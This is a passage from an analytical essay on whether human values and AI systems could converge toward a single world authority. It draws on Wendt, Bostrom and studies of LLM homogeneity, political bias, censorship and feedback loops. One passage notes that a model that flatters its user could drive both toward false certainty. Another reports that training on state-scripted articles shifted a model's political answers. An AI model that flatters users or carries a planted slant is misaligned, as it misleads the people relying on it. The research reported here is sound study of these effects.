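After ten steps, a world with a 1% pull toward agreement looks almost exactly like a world with none. If humanity has taken only its first few steps, the amount of agreement today can't show which of these worlds we live in. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. But the random walk is no evidence of future disagreement either, because it assumes there is no pull, which is the main point in dispute.

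The walkers could also be pulled towards each other rather than towards the truth, because they talk or want to get along. If this pull closes 1% of the gap between them before each step, the figures are the same as for a 1% pull to a fixed point. The pair may wander a long way from the truth together. That matters if the convergence has to be accurate, but the two could still share a government. The arithmetic has no real-world scale, because the length of a step is arbitrary and nobody knows how wide a gap a common government could survive.

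### What could pull people together

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that shared moral beliefs are more likely if realism is true and people can find out the moral truths. They expect the difficulty to be motivating people to act on those beliefs, because the correct morality might strike most people as weird or even alien.

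MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if moral anti-realism is true, people would want to follow their own morality but would have different ones. Their main reason is that ethics has many "free parameters", meaning questions that people's shared starting points leave open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. The method of reflection also has free parameters. One person may trust her first intuitions and another a simple theory, and they may differ over how far they are willing to move from their present views. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that expecting common human preferences to settle all this is like expecting two people to pick the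 same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

This argument is much weaker when the target is wider. Common human preferences may be far too weak to select one best experience but still strong enough to make nearly everyone want safety from murder and a future for their children. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is more likely to be either very broad or almost absent than to be shared by humans but not by aliens or AI systems. But they reach that view by assuming a narrow target. Rough agreement among humans might be enough for a world authority over human beings.

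However, a few free parameters, such as who counts, are political, and an authority could not put them off. The essay raises the possibility of digital minds designed never to complain about their servitude. A government that gives each person a vote would have to decide whether such minds are persons, and whether someone who makes a thousand copies of himself gets a thousand more votes. Two groups that disagreed on these questions could be unable to share an electorate, even if they agreed on almost everything else.

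Values might also converge for reasons that do not depend on moral truth. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer explains moral progress by cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it. On this view, institutions can store moral improvements and pass them on to later generations, who can add to them. Commentators on the Forethought essay suggested another reason, which is that they expected reflection to make them want other people to get what those people want. If most people came to feel this way, a common authority would be much easier to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse are sceptical because both parties would have changed enormously by then, and they compare the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

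### Whether people would act on the answer

Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong will be at least somewhat moved to avoid it. Others think that a person can believe an act is wrong and remain unmoved. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a problem either way. If the first view is right, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their interests, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If the second is right, people may accept that they ought to give and still keep their money.

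People may also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Even if you suspected that, after countless years of earnest thought, you would no longer see any reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of open-ended reflection on the good senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their more reflective selves as undesirably alien.

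This objection applies to a singleton better than the other objections do, because agreement can't create an authority unless people act on it. Once an authority exists, it needs less devotion from people. Most people pay taxes they would never have paid voluntarily, partly because they know that others have to pay too. But to create an authority, presidents and generals, who have the most to lose, would first have to give up power.

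Greater wealth might make people more generous, since someone who already has everything she wants for herself may spend the next billion on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this somewhat plausible, but today's billionaires give away little of what they could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion, or about 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit. A person might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have more enormous works of art than a rival has, and two rivals who each want to have the most can't both succeed, however rich they become.

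Unselfish values might spread through patience, even if no one is persuaded to adopt them. People who care about future generations have a reason to save more and perhaps to have more children, so over time they could come to hold most of the world's wealth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a patient person may be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology, and that the most important decisions may come too soon for this process to affect them.

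### Superintelligent advisers

Humans may be bad at ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bostrom's speculation that our greatest philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do the job. AI systems far more intelligent than any human could reason better about ethics. They could settle many factual disputes and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would then recognise. They might also run billions of simulated reflections on each person's behalf, each starting from a different place and lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

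MacAskill and Moorhouse think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can, yet they don't expect this to bring most people to the same view. AI advisers can correct errors, but people with different starting points and different ideas of how to reflect may still disagree once every error is corrected. Many people will not ask AI whether their views are wrong. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and they ask how to put it into practice but seldom whether it is mistaken. An environmentalist or a religious believer could likewise tell an AI system to reflect as long as it likes, provided that it never questions their central belief. Even a sound argument may fail to persuade someone who lacks the background to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest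 in 2500 BC.

Advisers would therefore help most with the first of Assadi's routes, where the dispute is really about facts. They would also help people pursue the aims they already have, so a government that asked only how to get a neighbour's province would be more likely to succeed.

Convergence depends heavily on how varied the AI advisers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine many kinds, trained in different ways and with different personalities, which would give people who started with similar views more room to diverge. If most of humanity instead consulted the same few systems, those systems could pull people toward the same views, even if the systems' answers were wrong. The random walk leaves out this common pull.

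## The case from AI systems that give everyone similar answers

A few AI systems could pull the world's views together only if most people used them, received similar answers, and adopted the views in those answers. If these users' writing then helped train later models, each generation of models could learn from a narrower range of views than the last.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, explain why people might come to write and think more alike. A language model learns to predict the next word from text in which rich, English-speaking societies are heavily overrepresented. Prediction favours likely continuations, so rare expressions and unusual ways of reasoning tend to drop out. Companies then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, which makes its style even less varied. Users absorb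 what the model produces and write more like it. On this account, people would converge on the outlook of well-off people in the English-speaking world and the global North rather than on a neutral average of humanity.

A small number of AI systems reach a great many users. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill argues that AI will do more and more of the economy's work, so choosing its character is like choosing a personality for the whole world's workforce. The same systems would advise heads of state and help ordinary people decide how to vote. A few people at a handful of companies currently choose that character. MacAskill expects people to hand over many decisions to AI, especially where they have no strong views, and to trust their AI advisers more over time.

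Only experiments on people can establish whether users adopt the answers, but researchers can study the rest of the argument on the models themselves.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose 100 open-ended requests like those real users make, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models and reported 25 of the models in detail. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1.

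Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The developer's country seemed to matter little. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similarity of 0.82 with one from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to advertise a phone case, the DeepSeek and OpenAI models both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores mean little unless we know how similar two different answers to the same request usually are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing answers that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because two texts about the same phone case, for example, share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a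 sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline similarity explains only part of the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 American models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, though time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and a human sample might have been fairly repetitive too, since Marcus Aurelius was already comparing time to a river in the second century. Rewording the request reliably made the models' answers more varied.

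Nobody outside the AI companies knows why their models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may use similar data or train on text that other models wrote. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives some support to the second explanation. It cites federal findings that leading Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and reproduce their abilities. The committees are not neutral about Chinese companies, but if they are right, some of the similarity comes from copying. The United States is trying to stop that copying, and the models could become less alike if it succeeds.

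### Similar principles, different decisions

Studies of values and politics bear more directly than phone advertisements on whether people could share a government.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models, including American, French and Chinese ones, ten questions from international values surveys. They placed the answers on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map of countries, where one axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten were all in the self-expression half, with GPT-4o at 3.66 and a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, at 3.38. An earlier study of five GPT models had similar results. Their answers resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

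The exact positions are unreliable. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendlier or more combative instruction could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the ratio exceeded 1, so a single survey could not reliably tell one model from the rest. A high ratio is not evidence against the models being alike, because it also rises when different models give nearly the same answers. The map's other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, provides better evidence that the models differ. The ten models ranged from about −1.7 to 4 on that axis, so they had much less in common than the first axis suggests.

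Models also leave out most of the disagreement within a country. When researchers ask them to answer as a "typical person", their answers vary far less than those of real survey respondents, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). If people did take their values from these models, they would probably converge on self-expression values, which could make them less willing to obey a world government.

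The most informative political comparison comes from Switzerland. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, with questions such as whether the country should have a national minimum wage. All the models landed in a small area left of centre, and a model's country of origin did not help predict its position. On average, two leading models agreed with each other more (92.3%) than two members of parliament from the same party did (88.6%).

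Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries for 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or a no. Eight models answered often enough to compare, and their similarity largely disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision in 47 cases and xAI's Grok in 29, so the two gave opposite answers at least 18 times. Grok answered yes to only three proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate. As a group, the models now agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums.

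Barmettler acknowledges that GPT-5.4 may have memorized some of the results, and a yes-or-no format exaggerates small differences. Even so, a common authority would have to make decisions of the second kind. Anyone who had seen only the questionnaire would have expected these systems to govern Switzerland similarly.

### The feedback loop

Even weak similarities between models could matter if each generation strengthened them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, many people try to estimate a quantity, such as the number of jobs a minimum wage would eliminate. Each user keeps collecting imperfect evidence and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and reports the result, which the users treat as independent evidence. But the result already includes each user's own earlier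 opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The system then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the system's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. An extra unit of confidence in the system gives every user λ₂ extra units. The system then takes back λ₁λ₂ units from each of them. With *N* − 1 users and one AI system, a complete round trip therefore multiplies the original unit by

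(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, new evidence eventually outweighs the echo and everyone arrives at the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence, and the whole group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cause this.

That low threshold depends on the assumption that the AI system gives each user no less weight as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each opinion when they hear from a larger group. If the AI system did the same and gave each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the formula would reduce to λ₂. The loop would then run away only if users trusted the system more than themselves.

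Users end up agreeing both above and below the threshold. The threshold determines only whether they agree on the truth, which matters less for world unity than the agreement itself. Users agree because the model assumes that everybody is trying to measure the same quantity. An Indian and a Pakistani who disagree about who should have Kashmir may not be doing that, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI system to reconcile them.

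The team also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all running on one small OpenAI model, held opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. The four topics included whether population decline would be good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted a supposed expert that only summarised the group's own opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions gathered near one end of the range. This is weak evidence about people because the agents were copies of one system, and the researchers told them how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts.

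The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

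The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure records only which concepts people mention. Two users who argue for opposite sides on abortion may mention nearly the same concepts, so a fall in variety could mean that people were discussing fewer subjects while disagreeing about them as much as ever.

### How the maker and the language change the answer

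Other researchers have found large differences between models by asking them about politically sensitive people and events. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire because the first request gives no hint of a test for opinions.

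Buyl and colleagues found that American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models designed for Arabic speakers differed most from the Western ones, and rated people associated with equality or minority rights lower. The study also found significant differences among American companies' models.

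On the most sensitive subjects, some models don't answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American ones refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu think these rules are an important cause, although their comparison can't prove it.

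Barmettler's questionnaire may have found no effect of nationality because it covered issues such as the Swiss minimum wage, in which the Chinese government has no stake. Chinese developers have strong political reasons to make their models answer differently when users ask about Taiwan or the Communist Party.

A single model can also give different answers in different languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and 15 changed their political stance with the language. GPT-5.2 was among the exceptions, so developers may be able to remove the inconsistency. Consistency likewise varied between models on the Swiss referendum proposals. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals, whereas a model from the French company Mistral did so on only half.

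Governments can influence these answers without regulating the company. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of Chinese web text of the kind that developers use for training. About 1.6% of the documents overlapped heavily with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the subject. After the team trained an American model further on only 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time.

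The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, Waight and colleagues found that commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own country's language where the state had more control over the media. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces geopolitical bias to a later stage, when developers adjust a trained model's behaviour. Both explanations could be partly right. Under either, people around the world could use the same American product and receive answers that suit their own governments.

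### National models that cross borders

Several governments want more direct control than this. Buyl and colleagues included GigaChat, from Russia's state-controlled Sberbank; Jais, from the Emirati company G42; and Teuken, a publicly funded German project whose designers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. In China's much larger system, 611 generative AI services had completed compulsory registration by November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS. The US House Homeland Security Committee says state investment funds and subsidised computing power help some Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

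American politicians have begun to respond in kind. A bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

But customers don't always follow their governments. Smalley (2026) reports in The Record article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen of the two House committees want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

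The committees argue that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". That is plausible for a chatbot that discusses politics, but the American companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A model used to count stock is unlikely to be asked about political topics such as Taiwan. Companies can also retrain an open-weight model, so they may adopt the technology without its developers' political views.

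Still, this trade makes it harder for governments to keep AI systems within national borders. China's government has told developers to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". But the House Homeland Security Committee says China has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If both governments tightened their controls, separate national systems would become more likely.

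### One culture, several blocs or a different adviser for each person

A single AI-shaped culture is most likely to form around matters on which people have weak opinions and governments have little interest. Models already share a recognisable style and often give similar answers to general questions of principle. MacAskill expects people to follow AI advice most readily where they don't have strong views, so AI could change how they write a letter of condolence or divide up the housework. Many people have strong views about their nation, so by the same reasoning AI would change those views much less.

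In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill favours AI systems that promote broad and fairly uncontroversial aims, such as helping people to reflect and to consider others, rather than one moral outlook. He also suggests that several democracies could write an AI system's constitution together, which would make the system less likely to serve one head of state. A shared AI character would then result from political agreement, whereas the convergence argument needs the shared character to come before the agreement.

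On questions that states try to control closely, several blocs seem more likely than a single worldwide view. Their borders might follow languages as well as countries, since even a product used worldwide can answer differently in Chinese and English. If people in each bloc relied on systems that gave similar answers, their views could converge with each other but not with those of other blocs. That would make it easier for each bloc to act as one, but not necessarily for the whole world to do so.

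Personalised models could produce even more variety. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that naming a country in the request already brings later GPT models' answers closer to that country's values in 71% to 81% of cases. But personalisation may not free people from the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues expect it only to replace one echo chamber shared by everybody with a separate one for each user.

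Their formula suggests that such a loop would be harder to start. With one user and one system, (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is λ₁λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one of them gives the other's opinion more weight than its own. A system that flatters its user might meet that condition, because it treats the user's opinion as better evidence than its own. Two neighbours with such systems could become certain of opposite things.

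AI systems can give people in different countries similar answers to some questions and conflicting answers to others. A Chinese engineer and an American one might get almost the same advice about raising their children but incompatible accounts of Taiwan's status, which a world authority would have to settle.

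## How agreement could turn into a world authority

Even if people everywhere agreed about Taiwan, something would still have to make the agreement binding. Wendt thinks the wish to be treated as an equal and the growing destructiveness of war will eventually drive states to create an authority that can do this. Bostrom suggests that a moral code might do this without a founding treaty, as long as its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders.

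### The wish for recognition

Like Fukuyama, Wendt builds on Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. Recognising someone means accepting limits on how you may treat them and owing them reasons if you overstep those limits. A master does not recognise his slave in this sense. Wendt calls it thin recognition when someone has the same legal standing as everyone else. Thick recognition is respect for what makes a person or nation special, such as being a great power or God's chosen people. Demands for thick recognition never end, but a world state would only have to get people to pursue them without violence.

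On this account, an order in which some people lack equal standing can't last, because holding them down takes money and soldiers. Hegel added that the master gains little from domination, because he can't value the respect of a slave he thinks worthless. Wendt concedes that many unequal orders have survived for a long time. He attributes this to fear, the difficulty of organising a revolt, and upbringing, which can persuade people that they deserve no better.

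Mutual recognition also changes the states involved. In Wendt's reading of the Peace of Westphalia, the European states that accepted one another's sovereignty in 1648 became a society with rules, which they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. Each state's rights now depended on the others, so each had a stake in the group. A shared "We" can therefore grow out of a bargain that governments made for selfish reasons, although they may not feel it at first.

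### Why fear of war is not enough

No authority stands above states, a condition political scientists call anarchy. A state that can't trust its neighbours arms itself, and the neighbours arm in response. When one state invents a better weapon, the others have to copy it to keep up, so wars between equals grow more destructive. Wendt borrows a comparison from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who likened states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states today to eggs, which break when they collide. Deudney concludes that states now have the same reason to accept a common power as individuals did in Hobbes's argument.

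People can have a reason to create a world state without knowing how to do it. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the American thinkers Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to one.

Wendt explains why fear alone might not produce a world authority. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. States that distrust one another also can't safely be the first to submit to a common authority, even if all of them would be better off once every state had done so. He concludes that people's idea of who "we" are has to widen as well, and he expects the struggle for recognition to widen it.

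### Wendt's five stages

Wendt describes his stages more as problems the world has to solve, in rough order of difficulty, than as periods of history. The world may skip some of them or slip back. He guesses that the process will take another one or two centuries, though he says the theory does not depend on the date.

In a system of states, no state recognises any other, and a strong state may conquer a weak one. Evenly matched states wear each other out until they accept each other's right to exist. If one state conquers all the others, its subjects will try to break away unless it grants them equal standing. In Wendt's view, a conqueror that did so would have created a stable world state without going through the remaining stages. So the theory predicts a world state, but not that it will form peacefully.

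In a society of states, governments respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars over territory. These wars kill many people even though the states survive. A soldier has less reason to die for a country whose existence nobody threatens, so people press their leaders to settle disputes in other ways. Their case grows stronger as weapons become more expensive and wars more destructive. Wendt leaves open whether this pressure works only in democracies.

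World society begins when states give up war with one another and start to recognise each other's citizens. Its weakness is that states have not promised to defend one another. If a revolution brought an aggressive government to power in one country, the others might not help the states it attacked. Wendt imagines three states, A, B and C. A and B are at peace, which saves both the expense of guarding their border. If C conquered B, A could face a hostile army on that border, so A has a reason to defend B. States that act on such reasons should survive more often than states that don't.

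Collective security turns this shared interest into a rule that states treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But each state still decides whether to keep the rule. It can leave and rearm, and it retains the right to decide which foreigners it may kill. In an early draft, Wendt called the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in his argument. He expects memories of earlier wars to discourage people from abandoning collective security. Governments that already defend foreigners on principle would also find it awkward to justify refusing to make that duty binding. Above all, weak states and individuals would keep demanding recognition that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the strong.

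The great powers have the least to gain from giving in to this demand. But Wendt argues that they will become less safe if they refuse, because more destructive weapons will reach smaller opponents, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, and because lesser states may join together to form new great powers. A rational great power would then prefer a common law that it could also rely on.

However, a great power can also try to stop others from getting dangerous weapons. The United States gave that reason for invading Iraq in 2003 and for bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Small states that have such weapons may not want a world authority either. North Korea built its bomb to protect its sovereignty and shows no interest in giving up the bomb for a seat in a world state.

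In the world state, a person's standing would no longer depend on her nationality, and the authority could stop a member from seceding. Groups usually define themselves partly against outsiders, but a world state would have none. Wendt suggests it could define itself against its own violent past, as Germany now does against the Nazi state.

### How much people would have to agree on

The 2003 theory requires people to agree on little more than equal standing for all and an end to war between states. Wendt thinks a world state must embrace nationalism, because groups will join a larger whole only if it recognises them as distinct. He applies the same reasoning to the break-up of the colonial empires, which increased the number of states but made it possible for formerly subject peoples to consent to a common authority.

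In Wendt's account, states move from one stage to the next mostly because of the destructiveness of war and the anger of those without equal standing. A shared identity comes later, as a result of dealing with these problems. It would therefore be misleading to cite Wendt as predicting that the world will unite because its cultures are growing alike.

Hegel himself did not expect recognition to spread this way. Lee explains in *Freedom, the State, and War* that Hegel thought people could be free only within a particular state, whose laws and institutions reconcile their rights with their interests. If Hegel was right, a country that settles its internal struggle for recognition could become more confrontational abroad, because citizens who feel at home in it have more to defend.

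Wendt's later version relies much more on shared values. In a talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) says that the moral case for a world state is now an essential part of his explanation of why one will come about. He assumes that liberal democracy will have spread everywhere. He argues that liberal democrats can't consistently defend each state's right to use force as it sees fit, because they believe that power should answer to the people it affects. If soldiers retook a gang-ridden part of Cleveland and killed hundreds of bystanders, Americans would hold someone responsible. The American invasion of Iraq affected Iraqis more than anyone, but those whose relatives died in it had no comparable recourse.

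Convergence plays a real part in this argument, but the argument requires a world of liberal democracies, and the V-Dem Institute estimates that most people now live in autocracies. Even if every country were a liberal democracy, voters might tolerate the inconsistency for generations, as they have tolerated others. They might also remove much of it through an institution far smaller than a world state, such as a court where foreigners could sue a government for wrongful deaths.

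Wendt also says that a world state might leave taxation to individual countries. If it had no power to tax them, it would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

### Could people refuse?

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon accepts that a world state is possible but denies that it is inevitable. Constructivism, which Wendt helped to found, holds that international politics depends on what people believe and choose, so history can move backward as well as forward. Shannon objects that Wendt now treats a world state as the product of anarchy, weapons and the desire for recognition, whether or not anybody intends it.

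Wendt anticipated this complaint in his draft, where he says that people choose the route and the speed, and remain responsible for what happens on the way. He says that those who believe a world state is coming may help to bring it about, and he advises governments to negotiate good terms early. He also warns that this belief could be used to justify war against anyone who resists, and names Nazism and Bolshevism as movements that tried to force history along. In Shannon and Wendt (2005), he replies that thinking about the end state makes people more aware of how their daily actions contribute to it, and gives them hope that humanity can decide its own fate.

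The reply explains why people's choices matter, but Shannon's objection was that people might choose not to form a world state. If one generation can refuse, it is not clear why every later generation couldn't do the same. Deudney also starts from the danger of war, but he doesn't think a world state is inevitable. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he thinks states may put up with anarchy even though it will sooner or later lead to nuclear war. Wendt expects each setback to be followed by greater progress toward a world state, but a large enough nuclear war might leave no survivors.

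It is also hard to say what would count against the theory. Wendt treats rebellion as a sign that people want recognition, and thinks people who don't rebel may want it without knowing. Mergers of states support the theory directly, and he interprets break-ups as preparation for later mergers. He does propose some tests, such as checking whether the same process explains how existing states formed, but admits they may not be decisive.

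A more recent critique draws on the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott's distinction between people who live under common rules while pursuing their own ends and people who unite to pursue a single purpose. A world state meant to deliver a just world order belongs to the second type, and people who share that purpose can disagree bitterly about what it requires.

The critique's main example is the UN Security Council. In 2013 all five permanent members backed a resolution on destroying Syria's chemical weapons. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden then each spoke for a "We" that he said was defending international law, and accused the other side of undermining it.

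Wendt could answer that ten years is a short time in a process that may take two centuries. He could add that a great power's ability to block action against itself is the defect he expects to make collective security fail. But he would still have to explain why rival groups would end up with one common "We" when they could go on living with two.

### A code that rewards its followers

Bostrom's moral code would not have to be founded at a particular moment. But it can spread through self-interest only if enough people already follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance effectively. To amount to a singleton (a single world decision-maker), it would also have to be detailed enough to coordinate everyone's actions.

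Bostrom gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows what "enough" might mean. Suppose that people meet at random and that a share *p* of them already follow the code. Followers give a benefit *b* to anyone they take for a follower. Following the code costs *c*, which covers all its demands, including the favours. If everyone can tell who follows the code, a follower can expect *bp* − *c* and a non-follower gets nothing. Joining therefore pays when

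*p* > *c*/*b*

If the benefit is 10 and the cost is 3, joining is worthwhile once 30% of people follow the code. Above that level, each new follower makes joining more attractive, so the code spreads to everyone. Below it, following the code leaves people worse off, so the code dies out unless they have another reason to keep it.

Now suppose that people make mistakes. They judge correctly whether someone follows the code with probability *m*, so they take a true follower for a follower with probability *m* and a cheat for a follower with probability 1 − *m*. A follower can expect *bpm* − *c*, and a non-follower *bp*(1 − *m*). The difference between the two is *bp*(2*m* − 1) − *c*, so when *m* is above one half, joining pays if

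*p* > *c*/(*b*(2*m* − 1))

| How often people judge correctly | Share that must already follow (*b* = 10, *c* = 3) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 60% | Joining never pays |

At 60% accuracy the formula gives 150%, which is impossible. Pretending to follow the code works so well that people would benefit from cheating even if everyone else followed it. With these gains and losses, accuracy has to exceed 65% for self-interest alone to sustain the code.

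Technology could therefore determine whether such a code can spread. Bostrom expects better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and thinks wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form. In the model, surveillance and lie detection raise *m*, and cryptography would lower it if it let people hide what they do. A code that requires people to keep their soldiers at home is much easier to check than one that requires sincerity.

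Self-interest also can't explain how the code gets its first followers. Early followers might join out of conviction, or they might live close together. In a village whose members deal mostly with one another, following the code can benefit them even if hardly anyone elsewhere has heard of it.

### Bad codes and rival codes

The formula does not depend on whether the code is good. Suppose the code also requires followers to do something harmful, such as poisoning a shared river, and the damage to each person, follower or not, rises to 8 when everyone takes part. Each person is still better off joining once more than 30% of people follow the code, because someone who stays out suffers from the poisoned river anyway and also loses the favours. When everyone has joined, each person has 10 − 3 − 8 = −1, which is worse than the zero they would have had without the code.

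Foot-binding in China worked somewhat like this. Many families bound their daughters' feet because a girl with natural feet was hard to marry off, and each family that did so made refusal riskier for the others. In the late nineteenth century, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so a family that joined no longer had to fear for its daughter's marriage prospects. With help from official bans, the practice disappeared in many places within a generation or so.

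Reformers who opposed foot-binding could point to other societies, where women with natural feet married without difficulty. If a harmful social code spread to the whole world, reformers would have no such example. Bostrom sees the same danger in any bad singleton, and Hanson has a similar worry about a single world culture.

Rival codes can also stop each other from becoming universal. Suppose two blocs have different codes, each with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 10 if everyone a person deals with follows it. People in both blocs have 80% of their dealings with their own side. A member who keeps her bloc's code gets 8 − 3 = 5. If she alone switched but kept dealing with the same people, she would get 2 − 3 = −1. Following both codes, if the codes were compatible, would give her 10 − 6 = 4. Members of both blocs therefore do best by keeping only their own code.

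The relative size of the blocs makes no difference as long as people deal mostly with members of their own bloc. If people mixed at random, a bloc with only a fifth of the world's population would soon collapse, because its members would get 2 − 3 = −1 by staying and 8 − 3 = 5 by switching. Trade, travel and migration between blocs therefore help one code to win. But a code that spreads within a bloc by rewarding people for dealing with fellow followers also gives them a reason to avoid everyone else, which can keep it from spreading further.

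### Whether shunning outsiders is peaceful

Refusing to do someone a favour is not an attack, and in the simple model a person who never joins gets nothing from the code but is no worse off than before it existed. Real outsiders may lose things they already depend on, such as export markets or medicines, when followers stop dealing with them. The UN Charter lists the interruption of trade among the measures that do not involve armed force, but the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s contributed to severe shortages of food and medicine, and warships stopped vessels at sea to enforce it.

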